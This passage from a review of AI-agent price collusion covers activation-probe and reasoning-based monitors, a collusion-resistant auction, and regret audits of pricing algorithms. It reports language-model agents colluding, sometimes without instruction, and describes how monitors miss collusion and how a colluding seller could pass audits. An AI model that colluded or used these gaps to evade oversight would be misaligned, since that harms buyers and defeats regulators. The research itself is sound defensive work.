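Riemer and colleagues reject the objection that collusion in a small simulated market proves little about real ones. They argue that this reasoning would rule out every simulation, and that nobody can measure excess profit in a real market where demand is unknown. They found that random variation in demand of up to 50 percent left the profit gain at about 0.46. They also argue that real markets make collusion easier, because competitors and demand patterns are often stable. That may be true of two petrol stations,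 but the number of sellers also matters. Keppo and colleagues found that prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two patient agents and 36 percent with three, but only 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five.

Another objection is that the law should not hold machines to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow each other's prices. The reply is that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because people find it hard to sustain and courts find it hard to prove. Whether that reason still holds depends on how easily agents collude. GPT-5.4's profit gain of 0.20 under plain instructions is much weaker evidence that they collude easily than the small model's 0.44.

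Existing law might also be flexible enough to handle collusion among AI agents, since courts already infer coordination from economic evidence. Riemer and colleagues answer that prices can be high for innocent reasons, so a regulator who sees only the outcome will either do nothing or punish lawful firms. They see a recent California law as a first step because it protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. Certification avoids part of this problem by testing agents in simulated markets where the examiners know the competitive price.

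The remaining objection is that technical safeguards and market pressure will solve the problem without a mandate. Riemer and colleagues reply that agents in their experiments colluded despite randomness and instructions, and that firms will prefer the agents that earn the most. The GPT-5.4 results weaken their point about instructions, but not their point about incentives. In their conference slides, Riemer and colleagues add that steered agents could improve on today's markets, where they believe tacit collusion is already widespread.

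## Reading collusion from activations, and an auction that acts on it

Certification tests an agent before it enters a market. A regulator, a platform or the model's developer could also monitor agents while they trade, by reading their written reasoning or their activations. An auctioneer that knows which bidders are probably colluding can treat their bids differently.

### Honest reasoning that reveals little

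In Riemer and colleagues' experiments, judges who read the agents' reasoning missed the collusion that steering produced. Lee and Park found that reasoning can accurately describe how agents set their prices and still give an auditor no reason for suspicion, so the judges may have missed the collusion even if the reasoning they read was accurate.

They compared reasoning with behaviour using two measures, the structural match and the intent gap. For the structural match, a separate language model listed the causal claims in an agent's reasoning, for example that the rival's price affects the agent's profit. Statistical tests identified which variables helped to predict which others. The match is 1 when the claims and the test results agree completely. The intent gap compares how often an agent's words were competitive, cooperative or neutral with how often its prices were, and is 0 when the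 proportions are the same. The table shows five of the nine models in the two-seller market.

| Model | Profit gain | Structural match | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Across all nine models, the structural match had no significant correlation with profit gain. The five models with the largest intent gaps all earned less than they would have under competition. An auditor who looked first for agents whose words and actions differ would therefore have started with models that were not profiting from collusion.

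GPT-5's reasoning correctly identified what influenced its prices, but a competitive seller's reasoning could have looked much the same, since a rival's price matters in any market. The two Claude models' reasoning included plans to cooperate, and their prices matched those plans. Lee and Park accept that a regulator who read this reasoning could recognise the coordination, but there would be no inconsistency between the reasoning and the prices to prompt a closer look. They did not test how often a reader would notice the coordination.

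The intent gap is also crude, because it counts a price as cooperative only if it is above the rival's previous price. Two sellers that both keep charging the monopoly price therefore count as neutral.

### Scoring a group of agents

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, use the agents' activations instead. Their framework, HELIOS, uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. Other researchers had already used probes to detect deception by a single model. Collusion is harder to detect because it involves at least two agents, and any group of them could be colluding. Among $n$ agents, there are $2^n-n-1$ possible groups of two or more, which is 11 groups for four agents and 1,013 for ten. The monitor has to combine the agents' probe scores into one number that is high whichever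 group is colluding.

Rose and colleagues trained the probes on simulated committees from their benchmark, NARCBench. In each of 50 scenarios, such as choosing which patient receives a liver, four agents discussed two options and voted. In the collusive version, two of them had secret instructions to steer the vote and a private channel for planning. The researchers kept the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination. The probe learned a direction $d$ that separates the colluders' activations from the honest agents'. An agent with activations $z$ gets the score $s = z\cdot d$.

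HELIOS has two main ways of pooling four scores. With the scores in descending order, they are

$$S_{\text{peak}} = s_{[1]}, \qquad S_{\text{split}} = \frac{s_{[1]}+s_{[2]}}{2}-\frac{s_{[3]}+s_{[4]}}{2}.$$

Peak Suspicion is the highest score, and Deception Split is the average of the top two scores minus the average of the other two. If the scores are 3.0, 0.2, 0.0 and −0.2, Peak Suspicion is 3.0 and Deception Split is 1.7. If they are 3.2, 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9, Peak Suspicion is 3.2 but Deception Split is only 0.2. A new task might raise every agent's score without any collusion, which would cause a false alarm with Peak Suspicion but not with Deception Split. But Deception Split misses collusion when all four agents take part, which is a serious weakness.

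Both formulas come from the generalised likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\text{highest likelihood of the scores if some group colludes}}{\text{highest likelihood of the scores if nobody colludes}}.$$

A high $\Lambda$ corresponds to a high $S_{\text{peak}}$ if one colluder stands out and the monitor knows the usual level of honest scores. It corresponds to a high $S_{\text{split}}$ if exactly two of four agents collude and the monitor doesn't know that level. Both results assume that the scores are independent and normally distributed.

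Neither formula is guaranteed to be the best. When a monitor has to choose between two fully specified possibilities, the likelihood ratio catches the most cases for any given rate of false alarms (the Neyman–Pearson lemma, 1933). But "some group is colluding" covers many possibilities, and a good test for one may be a poor test for another. Rose and colleagues give the example of an agent that a monitor scores repeatedly. The best test uses the agent's highest score if it colludes rarely but with a strong signal, and adds up its scores if it colludes almost all the time with a faint signal. They know of no test that is best in every case and think there probably isn't one.

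They therefore also tried three methods without this theoretical basis. The Asymmetry Probe is a classifier that uses four summary statistics of the scores. Sorted Concatenation is a classifier that uses all the agents' activations together. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

### How well the probes transferred

The researchers measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With 20 collusive and 20 honest runs, there are 400 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.99 means about four are in the wrong order.

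After training the probes on the committees, the researchers tested them, without further training, on two kinds of unfamiliar task. One was a card game in which two of the four players shared information through a hidden signal. The other was a set of six office tasks, such as reviewing code, recommending shares and writing a news article, in which two agents worked together to mislead the rest.

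| Model | Hidden signal: Peak Suspicion | Hidden signal: Deception Split | Hidden signal: best of five | Office tasks: Peak Suspicion | Office tasks: Deception Split | Office tasks: best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
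| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

On the hidden-signal task, the best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00, but a monitor would have to know in advance which method to use. The best for GPT-OSS-20B was Activation Alignment, which did slightly worse than guessing on Qwen3-32B's office tasks. Deception Split did worse than guessing on GPT-OSS-20B's card games.

Language models that read the players' conversation had mixed results on the hidden-signal task. A Qwen3-32B judge caught 1 of the 20 collusive games. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, honest or not, when it had no examples. With examples from the committees, the same material the probes were trained on, it caught 11 and raised no false alarms. With examples of this kind of signalling, it caught all 20, again with no false alarms. Reading text can therefore work when the monitor is given examples of the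 signalling it needs to detect.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. On the office tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38 percent of collusive runs with the threshold set to flag 1 percent of honest ones. If one run in a hundred were collusive, 10,000 runs would produce 38 correct alarms and 99 false ones. These figures are rough because the office tasks included only 36 honest runs. Rose and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over repeated interactions, which suits agents that trade every day, but they have not tested this.

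Larger groups also made detection harder on the office tasks. With two colluders among eight Qwen3-32B agents, Peak Suspicion's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.51 and Deception Split's from 0.88 to 0.58. On the hidden-signal task, both still scored 1.00 with eight agents. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated had a smaller effect, lowering Deception Split's average across both kinds of task from 0.89 to 0.82.

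### Collusion that nobody ordered

The colluders' prompts told them to coordinate secretly, so the probe may have learned to recognise such instructions rather than collusion. Rose and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts to prevent this. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it performed no better than chance. But all of those agents had honest instructions, so this check can't rule the problem out.

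Collusion that arises without instructions is a better test. The researchers used a task much like Cahyono's code-checking experiment, where a message limit kept agents from properly checking each other's work before accepting it. At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds. According to Claude Sonnet 5, the agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of those rounds.

The probes did not detect the collusion reliably. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three methods did about as well as guessing. Deception Split may have failed partly because, when both agents collude, there is no honest agent to compare them with, but that cannot explain why Peak Suspicion failed too. It is also unclear whether the agents were deliberately colluding or just judging badly. If they were judging badly, there was no deception for a probe to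 detect.

In another experiment, agents could find a note asking for help on a shared message board and post a solution there. The best AUROC was 0.74, but only four agents posted a solution, and the researchers had trained the probe on a different model. Neither experiment involved prices. Pricing agents that keep prices high without instructions resemble these cases more than they resemble the committees, so the near-perfect scores are a poor guide to how well probes would work in a market.

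Monitoring activations also requires access to every agent. A company that runs all the agents has that access, and a model's developer can run probes on its own models even when customers can't. But when competing firms use models from several developers, no single monitor can see all the activations unless the developers cooperate or the law requires them to.

### Putting the labels into the price

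Any practical detector will make mistakes. Kudva and colleagues designed an auction, the Conditional-Posted Price mechanism (C-PoP), to make good use of an imperfect one. The auction sells one or more identical items to bidders who each want one. A classifier first labels every bidder as honest or colluding. The labels could come from past bids or, in principle, from probes.

The auctioneer sets a single price using only the bids of those labelled honest. It first examines all of these bids except the k highest, where k is the number of items. It then either sets the price or examines the next lowest bid, and repeats this choice until it sets the price. The price must be at least as high as every bid examined, so nobody who influenced the price can win. The auctioneer offers the items to the bidders labelled honest, then offers any left over to the other bidders at the same price. If more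 bidders are willing to pay than there are items available, it draws lots.

If all the labels are correct, nobody gains by misreporting a value. An honest winner's bid does not affect the price, and the ring's bids affect neither the price nor the number of items left for the ring.

Suppose one item is for sale and each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between \$0 and \$100. Ann and Ben are honest and value the item at \$30 and \$20. Carl and Dora form a ring and value it at \$90 and \$50. In an ordinary second-price auction without collusion, Carl would pay \$50. If Dora stays out, he pays \$30.

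Under C-PoP, an auctioneer that wants the highest revenue examines only Ben's bid. In units of \$100, it chooses the price $p$ that maximises

$$p\left(1-p^2\cdot\frac{p-0.2}{0.8}\right).$$

The item goes unsold only if Ann's value and both ring members' values are below $p$. The ring members' values are both below $p$ with probability $p^2$. Ann's value is between Ben's 0.2 and 1, so it is below $p$ with probability $(p-0.2)/0.8$. The best price is about \$64. Ann declines and Carl buys, so the ring pays \$64 instead of \$30.

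If Ann instead values the item at \$75, she buys it for \$64, although Carl values it more and would have had to pay \$75 in the second-price auction. Averaged over all possible values, C-PoP would raise about \$55 in this market, compared with \$57 from the second-price auction with the ring. The second-price auction would raise \$60 with the best reserve against a ring of two, which is \$55 by Graham and Marshall's formula. That reserve depends only on the size of the ring, so the auctioneer wouldn't need to know who belongs to it.

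C-PoP does better against large rings. Kudva and colleagues simulated sales of ten items to 110 bidders under C-PoP and under the standard Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. When 90 percent of the bidders colluded, VCG earned 49 percent of what it would have earned without collusion. C-PoP with perfect labels earned at least 93 percent at every level of collusion. These figures assume that all values in the range are equally likely. When values came from an exponential distribution, where a few bidders value the item far more than the rest, the figures fell to 39 percent for VCG and 80 percent for C-PoP. The VCG auction had no reserve price. A fixed price, which works much like a reserve, earned slightly more than C-PoP but left honest bidders worse off, because the ring could enter extra bids in the draw for the items.

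### When the labels are wrong

If the classifier mislabels Dora as honest, she can influence the price, and the auctioneer thinks there is only one colluder. In the version where Ann values the item at \$30, the price then falls from \$64 to \$59 if Dora bids nothing, so the ring gains only a little.

Labelling an honest bidder as a colluder can do more damage. Suppose the classifier flags Ann when her value is \$75. The price rises to \$67, Ben declines, and Ann has to enter a draw with the ring. Dora bids above \$67 although the item is worth only \$50 to her, because she can pass it on to Carl if she is drawn. The wrong label reduces Ann's chance of winning from certainty to one in three.

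Kudva and colleagues prove a similar result for the general case. Their lower bound on the total value that bidders get from the items falls in proportion to the number of honest bidders flagged as colluders. The bound has no such penalty for missed colluders, but its starting point is an auction without them, so missing them can still lower the bound. It also assumes a particular bidding strategy for the ring. Still, the result suggests setting a detector's threshold high, so that it flags few honest bidders. At a strict threshold, the probes missed most collusion on the office tasks, but this auction is relatively robust to missed colluders.

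Probes would also be difficult to use with C-PoP because it needs a label for every bidder, and a group score such as Deception Split shows only that somebody is probably colluding. The individual scores could supply the labels, but Rose and colleagues mainly report how well the methods separate collusive runs from honest ones.

The simulations also leave it unclear how much a good detector would add. One version of the auction labelled each bidder by coin toss. When values were uniformly distributed, it kept at least 80 percent of the collusion-free revenue, total value and value to honest bidders at every level of collusion. The lowest result on any of these measures was 49 percent for the standard auction and 24 percent for the fixed price. A coin toss can't identify colluders, so much of the protection must come from the way the auction separates the bidders.

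### Doing without a detector

Economists have also designed auctions that resist collusion without identifying the colluders. In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (2006), Che and Kim show that a seller can often arrange payments so that its revenue is the same whatever the bidders report. Take two bidders with values between \$0 and \$100. Without collusion, the best auction is a second-price auction with a reserve of \$50, which raises \$41.67 on average. Let $T(v)$ be the average payment in that auction by a bidder with value $v$, and let $\bar T$ be its average over all values, which is \$20.83. The seller can keep the same rule for who wins but charge the bidders

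$$p_1 = T(b_1)-T(b_2)+\bar T, \qquad p_2 = T(b_2)-T(b_1)+\bar T.$$

The two payments always add up to $2\bar T$, or \$41.67, so no combination of bids can reduce the seller's revenue. A bidder that doesn't know the other's value still expects to pay $T(v)$ and has the same reasons to take part and bid honestly.

This works only if the bidders decide separately whether to take part and form the ring afterwards. If they can talk first, two bidders who value the item at \$10 and \$20 will both stay away rather than pay \$41.67 between them. In *Optimal Collusion-Proof Auctions* (2009), Che and Kim also let rings coordinate on who takes part, and find that the seller can still earn as much as without collusion in some cases, such as when at least one bidder is outside the ring. The seller can exploit the fact that the ring's members do not know one another's values.

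Kudva and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that colluders share all their information and act as a single bidder. Neither assumption clearly fits AI agents. Agents that meet in repeated auctions can reach an understanding before the next one begins, so the 2006 assumption about timing is doubtful. Agents with different owners may still have private information about what an item is worth. Copies of one model that work from similar data could probably guess each other's values quite well, and the seller would then lose much of the advantage the 2009 result depends on.

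## Requiring learning algorithms that cannot collude

If every seller's software used a learning algorithm that can't sustain collusion, nobody would have to identify colluders. Computer scientists have proved that some learning algorithms have this property. No such proof exists for steering vectors or instructions, so restricting how pricing software learns would offer the strongest guarantee of any agent-side fix. The proofs rely on a measure called regret.

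### Regret and swap regret

A seller's regret is the extra profit per period it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, if its rivals' prices had stayed the same:

$$R=\max_{p}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_t(p)-u_t(p_t)\bigr].$$

Here $T$ is the number of periods, $p_t$ is the price the seller charged in period $t$, and $u_t(p)$ is the profit it would have made at price $p$ against the prices its rivals actually charged. If both sellers in the logit market always charge the monopoly price, each has a regret of 7.42, the same as the temptation in the patience condition. Regret is zero if both always charge the competitive price. A no-regret algorithm brings regret down to zero or below in the long run, whatever the rivals do.

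The formula deliberately ignores how rivals would have reacted to a different price. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) cite a 1988 case in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* in which Judge Breyer asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". Although it is hard to give a manager such an order, a programmer can write an algorithm that follows it.

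Hartline, Long and Zhang argue that requiring low regret is not enough, because a seller with private information can collude and still have no regret. In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two products are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Seller 1 has no regret because it earns about 0.178 per buyer, while the best single price would have earned it 0.177.

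Swap regret is stricter. It allows a different replacement for each price the seller used:

$$R_{\text{swap}}=\max_{\sigma}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_t(\sigma(p_t))-u_t(p_t)\bigr],$$

where $\sigma$ is any rule that replaces every use of one price by another. If seller 1 had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and still charged 0.30 to the other buyers, it would have earned 0.191. Its swap regret is therefore positive.

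If no seller has swap regret, the market is in a correlated equilibrium, where each price a seller uses is the most profitable response to what its rivals tend to charge at the same time. Prices can still move together, as when hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays, but no seller gives up immediate profit to keep prices high. Algorithms that achieve this have existed for about twenty years, and a seller can use one whatever its rivals do.

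### Testing for it from sales data

To measure a seller's regret, an auditor needs to know how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. Hartline and colleagues use random variation in the seller's own prices to produce estimates that are correct on average. The software records each price, the resulting sales, and the probability with which it chose that price. If the software charged 0.60 with a probability of one in ten, the auditor estimates sales at 0.60 by multiplying that period's sales by ten, and counts zero for periods when the software charged a different price.

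The auditor then calculates swap regret for each plausible value of the seller's cost, takes the lowest result, adds a margin for statistical error, and compares the total with a threshold. The auditor needs neither the source code nor data from rivals.

The original test covered only sellers that charged every possible price with some minimum probability. With ten prices and a minimum of 1 percent each, a firm could meet this requirement by charging a random price in one period out of ten. Hartline, Wang and Zhang drop the requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), but they assume the worst about prices the seller never tries. If a seller always charges 0.50 and sells to 40 percent of buyers, the auditor assumes that it would have sold to 40 percent at 0.95 and to everyone at 0.45. Such a seller fails even if 0.50 is the competitive price, so in practice it still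 has to try other prices.

A colluding seller can also pass if the regulator is unsure of its costs. The refinement includes a simulation of the same two-seller market using Q-learning programs without memory, like those in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions. Most of the 100 runs ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but would have been only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller fails if the regulator knows its cost but passes if the regulator considers 0.3 plausible. Hartline, Wang and Zhang therefore want regulators to investigate costs, and suggest that regulators could require outside suppliers of pricing software to log the costs their customers enter.

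These regret figures are small because profit changes little near the best price. In the logit market, two sellers that both charge 1.60 earn 27.2 each, a profit gain of 0.43. Either could earn only 0.52 more by switching to its best response, so a regulator would have to measure regret to within 2 percent of profit to catch them.

Auditing a seller with 95 percent confidence takes an enormous amount of data. By the audit's formula, the margin of error for the simulated seller would still be about 150 after a million periods, although profit can't exceed 1 per period, so every seller would fail. Reducing the margin to 0.006 would take around 600 trillion periods. The formula covers the worst case, and the simulation compared the estimates with the threshold without adding this margin, so a sharper analysis might justify a much smaller one. Hartline, Wang and Zhang leave that analysis as an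 open problem and recommend the audit mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

### High prices without a threat

The guarantee also depends on every seller complying. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that a no-regret seller can end up charging high prices when its rival follows a different rule, even if the rival never threatens anyone.

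In their simplest market, all buyers buy from the cheaper of two sellers, costs are zero and the highest possible price is 1. Competition would bring the price close to zero. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm. The second draws its price at random each period from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the first does.

Suppose the second seller's price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the first seller charges $p$, it is cheaper with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average. Its algorithm learns to charge 0.50, which earns 0.25. The second seller is then cheaper half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125. Buyers pay an average of 0.375.

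The second seller can do better by choosing high prices more often. Suppose it never charges less than 0.37 and, for any higher price $p$, charges more than $p$ with probability $0.37/p$. The first seller then earns about 0.37 at any price between 0.37 and 1, because a higher price exactly offsets the lower chance of a sale. By adjusting this distribution slightly, the second seller can make a price just below 1 the first seller's best choice. The second seller usually undercuts that price and also earns about 0.37. Buyers pay about 0.74, which matches what Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically.

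If the first seller's algorithm also avoids swap regret, neither seller has a reason to change its algorithm. The second seller could earn more in any one period by charging just under the first seller's price, but if it did so regularly, the first seller's algorithm would learn to charge less.

Something similar can happen in the logit market. If one seller always charges 1.64, its rival's most profitable price is about 1.55. The seller with the fixed price then earns 23.7 and the rival earns 29.5, both more than the competitive profit of 22.29. Economists have long known that one firm can raise prices by leading in this way, and doing so becomes easier when the other firm's software is certain to follow.

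This does not contradict the results about swap regret, because the second seller has high swap regret and would fail the audit. But auditing only the first seller would reveal nothing wrong. The number of sellers also matters. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) find in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* that one no-regret seller can bring prices down in a larger market.

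Requiring only ordinary no-regret algorithms would leave more room for collusion. Hartline, Wang and Zhang construct a market in which neither seller has private information and one manipulates a rival that uses a common type of no-regret algorithm. Both sellers charge more than the competitive price in a substantial share of periods and earn more than they could in any correlated equilibrium, yet neither has any regret in the long run.

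### Giving up prices that keep losing

In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah examine which algorithms are safe in the logit market. They first simulated two standard no-regret algorithms, with fifteen possible prices and a million periods. Multiplicative weights charges a price more often the more that price would have earned in the past. Follow the perturbed leader adds random noise to each price's past earnings and charges the price with the highest total. With either algorithm, the two sellers settled at the competitive price, while two Q-learning programs colluded.

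The lack of regret does not explain this. Nisan and Zerah prove that no-regret sellers can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a version of the market where costs are zero, buyers always buy from one of the sellers, and the competitive price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 3 in seven periods out of eight and 21 in the eighth. The table shows what one seller would earn per potential buyer by following this schedule or departing from it.

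| Seller's own prices | Profit when the rival charges 3 | Profit when the rival charges 21 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 21, on schedule | 1.50 | 10.50 | 2.63 |
| Always 2.80 | 1.54 | 2.80 | 1.70 |
| Always 18.16 | 0.00 | 17.16 | 2.14 |
| 2.56 instead of 3, and 18.16 instead of 21 | 1.56 | 17.16 | 3.51 |

No single price does as well as the schedule, so neither seller has any regret. A low price gives up profit in the periods when the rival charges 21, and a high price sells almost nothing in the other periods. The last row shows that each seller does have swap regret of about 0.88. An algorithm would have to be built to follow such a schedule, so the example is a warning about what the legal standard would permit and doesn't predict how ordinary software would behave.

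Nisan and Zerah's condition requires an algorithm to give up prices that have almost always done worse than some other price. They call a price $a$ "$\delta$-dominated" at time $t$ if there is another price $a'$ such that

$$\#\{s\le t:\;u_s(a)\ge u_s(a')\}\;\le\;\delta t.$$

A price $a$ is $\delta$-dominated by $a'$ if it has earned at least as much as $a'$ in no more than a share $\delta$ of the periods so far. If 1.90 has earned less than 1.85 in 990 of 1,000 periods, it is 0.01-dominated. An algorithm is Domination-Avoiding if, for any small share $\varepsilon$, there is some $\delta$ above zero such that in the long run it charges $\delta$-dominated prices in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of periods.

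The schedule of 3 and 21 shows why two such sellers can't collude. A price of 18.16 earns more than 21 whether the rival charges 3 or 21, so both sellers stop charging 21. The periods in which they charged 21 then become a negligible part of the record. In all the other periods, 2.56 would have earned more than 3, so they stop charging 3 as well.

The proof for the logit market, including the standard version in which buyers can choose to buy nothing, applies the same argument to a list of possible prices. If the highest price on the list is well above the competitive price, the next one down earns more whatever the rival charges. Both sellers eventually abandon the highest price, and the argument repeats for the highest price that remains. The same reasoning eliminates prices that are too low, starting from the lowest. The sellers then almost always charge prices within two steps of the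 competitive one. If the possible prices are 0.04 apart, that means between about 1.39 and 1.55.

All algorithms without swap regret are Domination-Avoiding, and so are many simpler ones, including multiplicative weights. A program that remembers last period's prices and runs a separate Domination-Avoiding algorithm for each combination of them is also Domination-Avoiding. Nisan and Zerah attribute the collusion among Calvano and colleagues' programs to foresight rather than memory, since those programs also counted future profit.

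A ban on foresight would also affect harmless behaviour. A shop that offers a low introductory price to win regular customers gives up profit now for profit later, and a test based on immediate profit would count the discount as a mistake. Nisan and Zerah consider foresight the main limit of their result, because sufficiently clever agents will not meet the condition.

Another limitation is that the theorem describes the long run in a market that never changes, and gives no bound on how long the market takes to get there. For the market where the cheaper seller takes every buyer, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a bound for two sellers using common no-regret algorithms, but it grows with $k^{3k}$, where $k$ is the number of possible prices. With twenty prices, that factor is about $10^{78}$. The simulations suggest that the real time is far shorter, but even a million periods would take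 19 years if sellers set prices every ten minutes.

### Holding a language model to the standard

A language model has no fixed learning rule to check against these definitions. Its response to past prices depends on its training, its instructions and any notes it has written to itself. The audit avoids this problem because it uses only the record of prices and sales, and a regulator could in principle apply it to any seller.

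The record would be harder to produce for a language model. The auditor needs the probability of each price, but a model that reasons before it answers does not output one, so the firm would have to query it for the same price many times to estimate it. The refined audit can estimate the probabilities from prices in neighbouring periods if the probabilities change slowly, but a language model may change its pricing abruptly after a single new note. The firm would also have much less data than the formula requires, since a seller that changes its price every ten minutes produces only about 53,000 observations a year.

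In a simulated market, the examiner knows the demand formula and can calculate regret exactly, without random prices. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) tested language models on standard learning problems and repeated games, and found that their average regret shrank over time in many cases but not all. It measured ordinary regret, which is not enough, as the schedule of 3 and 21 shows. *Colosseum* (2026) uses regret to audit language models for collusion in cooperative tasks. It avoids long interactions, where regret might come from learning rather than collusion, but a pricing test can't avoid them.

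Low regret in a simulation would also be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Hartline, Long and Zhang make this objection to all testing before deployment, because a pricing algorithm can face far more situations than anyone can simulate. The objection applies equally to the certificates that Riemer and colleagues propose. An audit of real sales has a similar weakness over time. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a colluding algorithm and a competitive one will pass if the coin picks the competitive one. The audit would therefore have to continue for as long as the seller used the software, including after every model upgrade.

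Many language models would fail the audit for reasons unrelated to collusion. Several of the models Lee and Park tested earned less than they would have under competition, and a seller that misprices its product has regret whether or not it colludes. Hartline, Wang and Zhang accept that their audit fails such sellers, arguing that algorithms that do optimise are readily available.

A firm that wanted to keep its language model could put a second program between the model and the market. Hartline, Wang and Zhang describe a proposal by Chassang and Ortner for a "pricing wrapper", a monitoring algorithm attached to the pricing software so that the two together have no regret. The language model could suggest prices, and the wrapper would override them when they kept earning less than the alternatives. The wrapper would also need to limit swap regret, or it would allow schemes like the schedule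 of 3 and 21. A regulator would then only have to verify the wrapper's rule and check that the firm had not bypassed it.

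## Markets where only some agents have been fixed

A wrapper, a steering vector or an instruction changes only the agents whose owners install it. Some firms will never install one, and others may remove it once they see what it costs them. A fix that works when every seller has it could be much less effective when only some do, depending on how the other agents respond to a seller that has stopped colluding.

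### One seller that stops colluding

Collina and colleagues analyzed a simple market in which $N$ sellers have no costs, prices run from 0 to 1, and the cheapest seller gets every buyer. Competition would bring the price close to 0, but the sellers use AI agents that keep it high. The agents' strategies form an equilibrium, so no seller could earn more in the long run by changing its agent's strategy. One seller then switches to a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best fixed price would have.

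That switch alone puts a ceiling on the price. Together the sellers earn at most 1 per period, so the one with the lowest profit earns at most $1/N$. It can't earn more after switching, or its old strategy would not have been its best. But a seller that earns so little and still has no regret must be facing cheap rivals. If their lowest price were above 0.5 in more than half of all periods, always charging 0.5 would have earned it more than 0.25. In general, if the switching seller earns $c$, its rivals' lowest price can exceed $p$ in at most a share $c/p$ of periods. Adding this up over all prices gives the highest possible average price:

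$$c+\int_c^1\frac{c}{p}\,dp \;=\; c\left(1+\ln\frac{1}{c}\right).$$

With $c=1/N$, the ceiling is $(1+\ln N)/N$, or 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred. Collina and colleagues state their result for any seller that earns no more than the median. For this larger group, their formula holds only up to a constant factor. Such a seller could earn up to $2/N$, which raises the ceiling to 0.52 for ten sellers and 0.10 for a hundred.

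The price can stay as high as 0.33 with ten sellers. Suppose all ten charge 1, and each watches one neighbour. If one seller switches to a no-regret algorithm and undercuts the others, the seller watching it starts to draw random prices between 0.10 and 1. It draws them from the kind of distribution that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues used to get a no-regret seller to raise its price. The other eight stay at 1. The seller that switched learns to charge just below 1, and buyers pay 0.33 on average.

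The effect depends on which seller switches to a no-regret algorithm. In another equilibrium, one seller always charges just under 1 and takes the whole market. The others charge 1 and threaten one another with a price war, but never threaten the seller that undercuts them. If that seller switches, it learns to charge the same price as before and nothing changes. Collina and colleagues suggest that regulators may therefore gain more from auditing the less profitable sellers, even though the most profitable ones look more suspicious.

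The ceiling also disappears if the other agents can adapt to the switch. They can agree to ignore the switched seller and punish only one another, which keeps the price close to 1 however many sellers there are. In the simplest version, the switched seller takes all the profit, which its rivals would be unlikely to accept for long. But Collina and colleagues construct a version for markets with at least four sellers in which the other agents keep a substantial share.

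Fixing more than one agent closes this gap. Suppose $M$ sellers switch and the average price is $D$. Together they earn at most $D$, so at least one of them earns no more than $D/M$. Using that as $c$ in the formula above gives

$$D \;\leq\; \frac{M}{e^{M-1}}.$$

The ceiling is 0.74 for two switching sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. It doesn't depend on the total number of sellers or on what the other agents do, so it holds even if those agents adapt. For one switching seller the formula gives 1, which sets no limit.

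Collina and colleagues meant their result for people who take over pricing from their firm's agent and follow a simple rule. Applying it to agents that have been fixed is an inference. The inference is safe for a wrapper that guarantees no regret, because the proof uses no other property of the seller. Nobody has shown that a steered or instructed language model meets that guarantee. The figures also depend on the cheapest seller getting every buyer. In the logit market, a more expensive seller keeps some of its customers, so its rivals have less influence over it.

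### Changing one agent of two

Keppo and colleagues ran the closest experimental test of a partial fix. They gave two DeepSeek-R1 agents different degrees of patience by setting only one agent's discount factor to zero, which is a simple agent-side fix. They also varied the number of sellers, the size of the models and the agents' access to data, with ten runs per setting.

| Sellers in the market | Average price | Increase over 1.47 | Position between competitive price (0%) and monopoly price (100%) |
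|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 73% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 32% |
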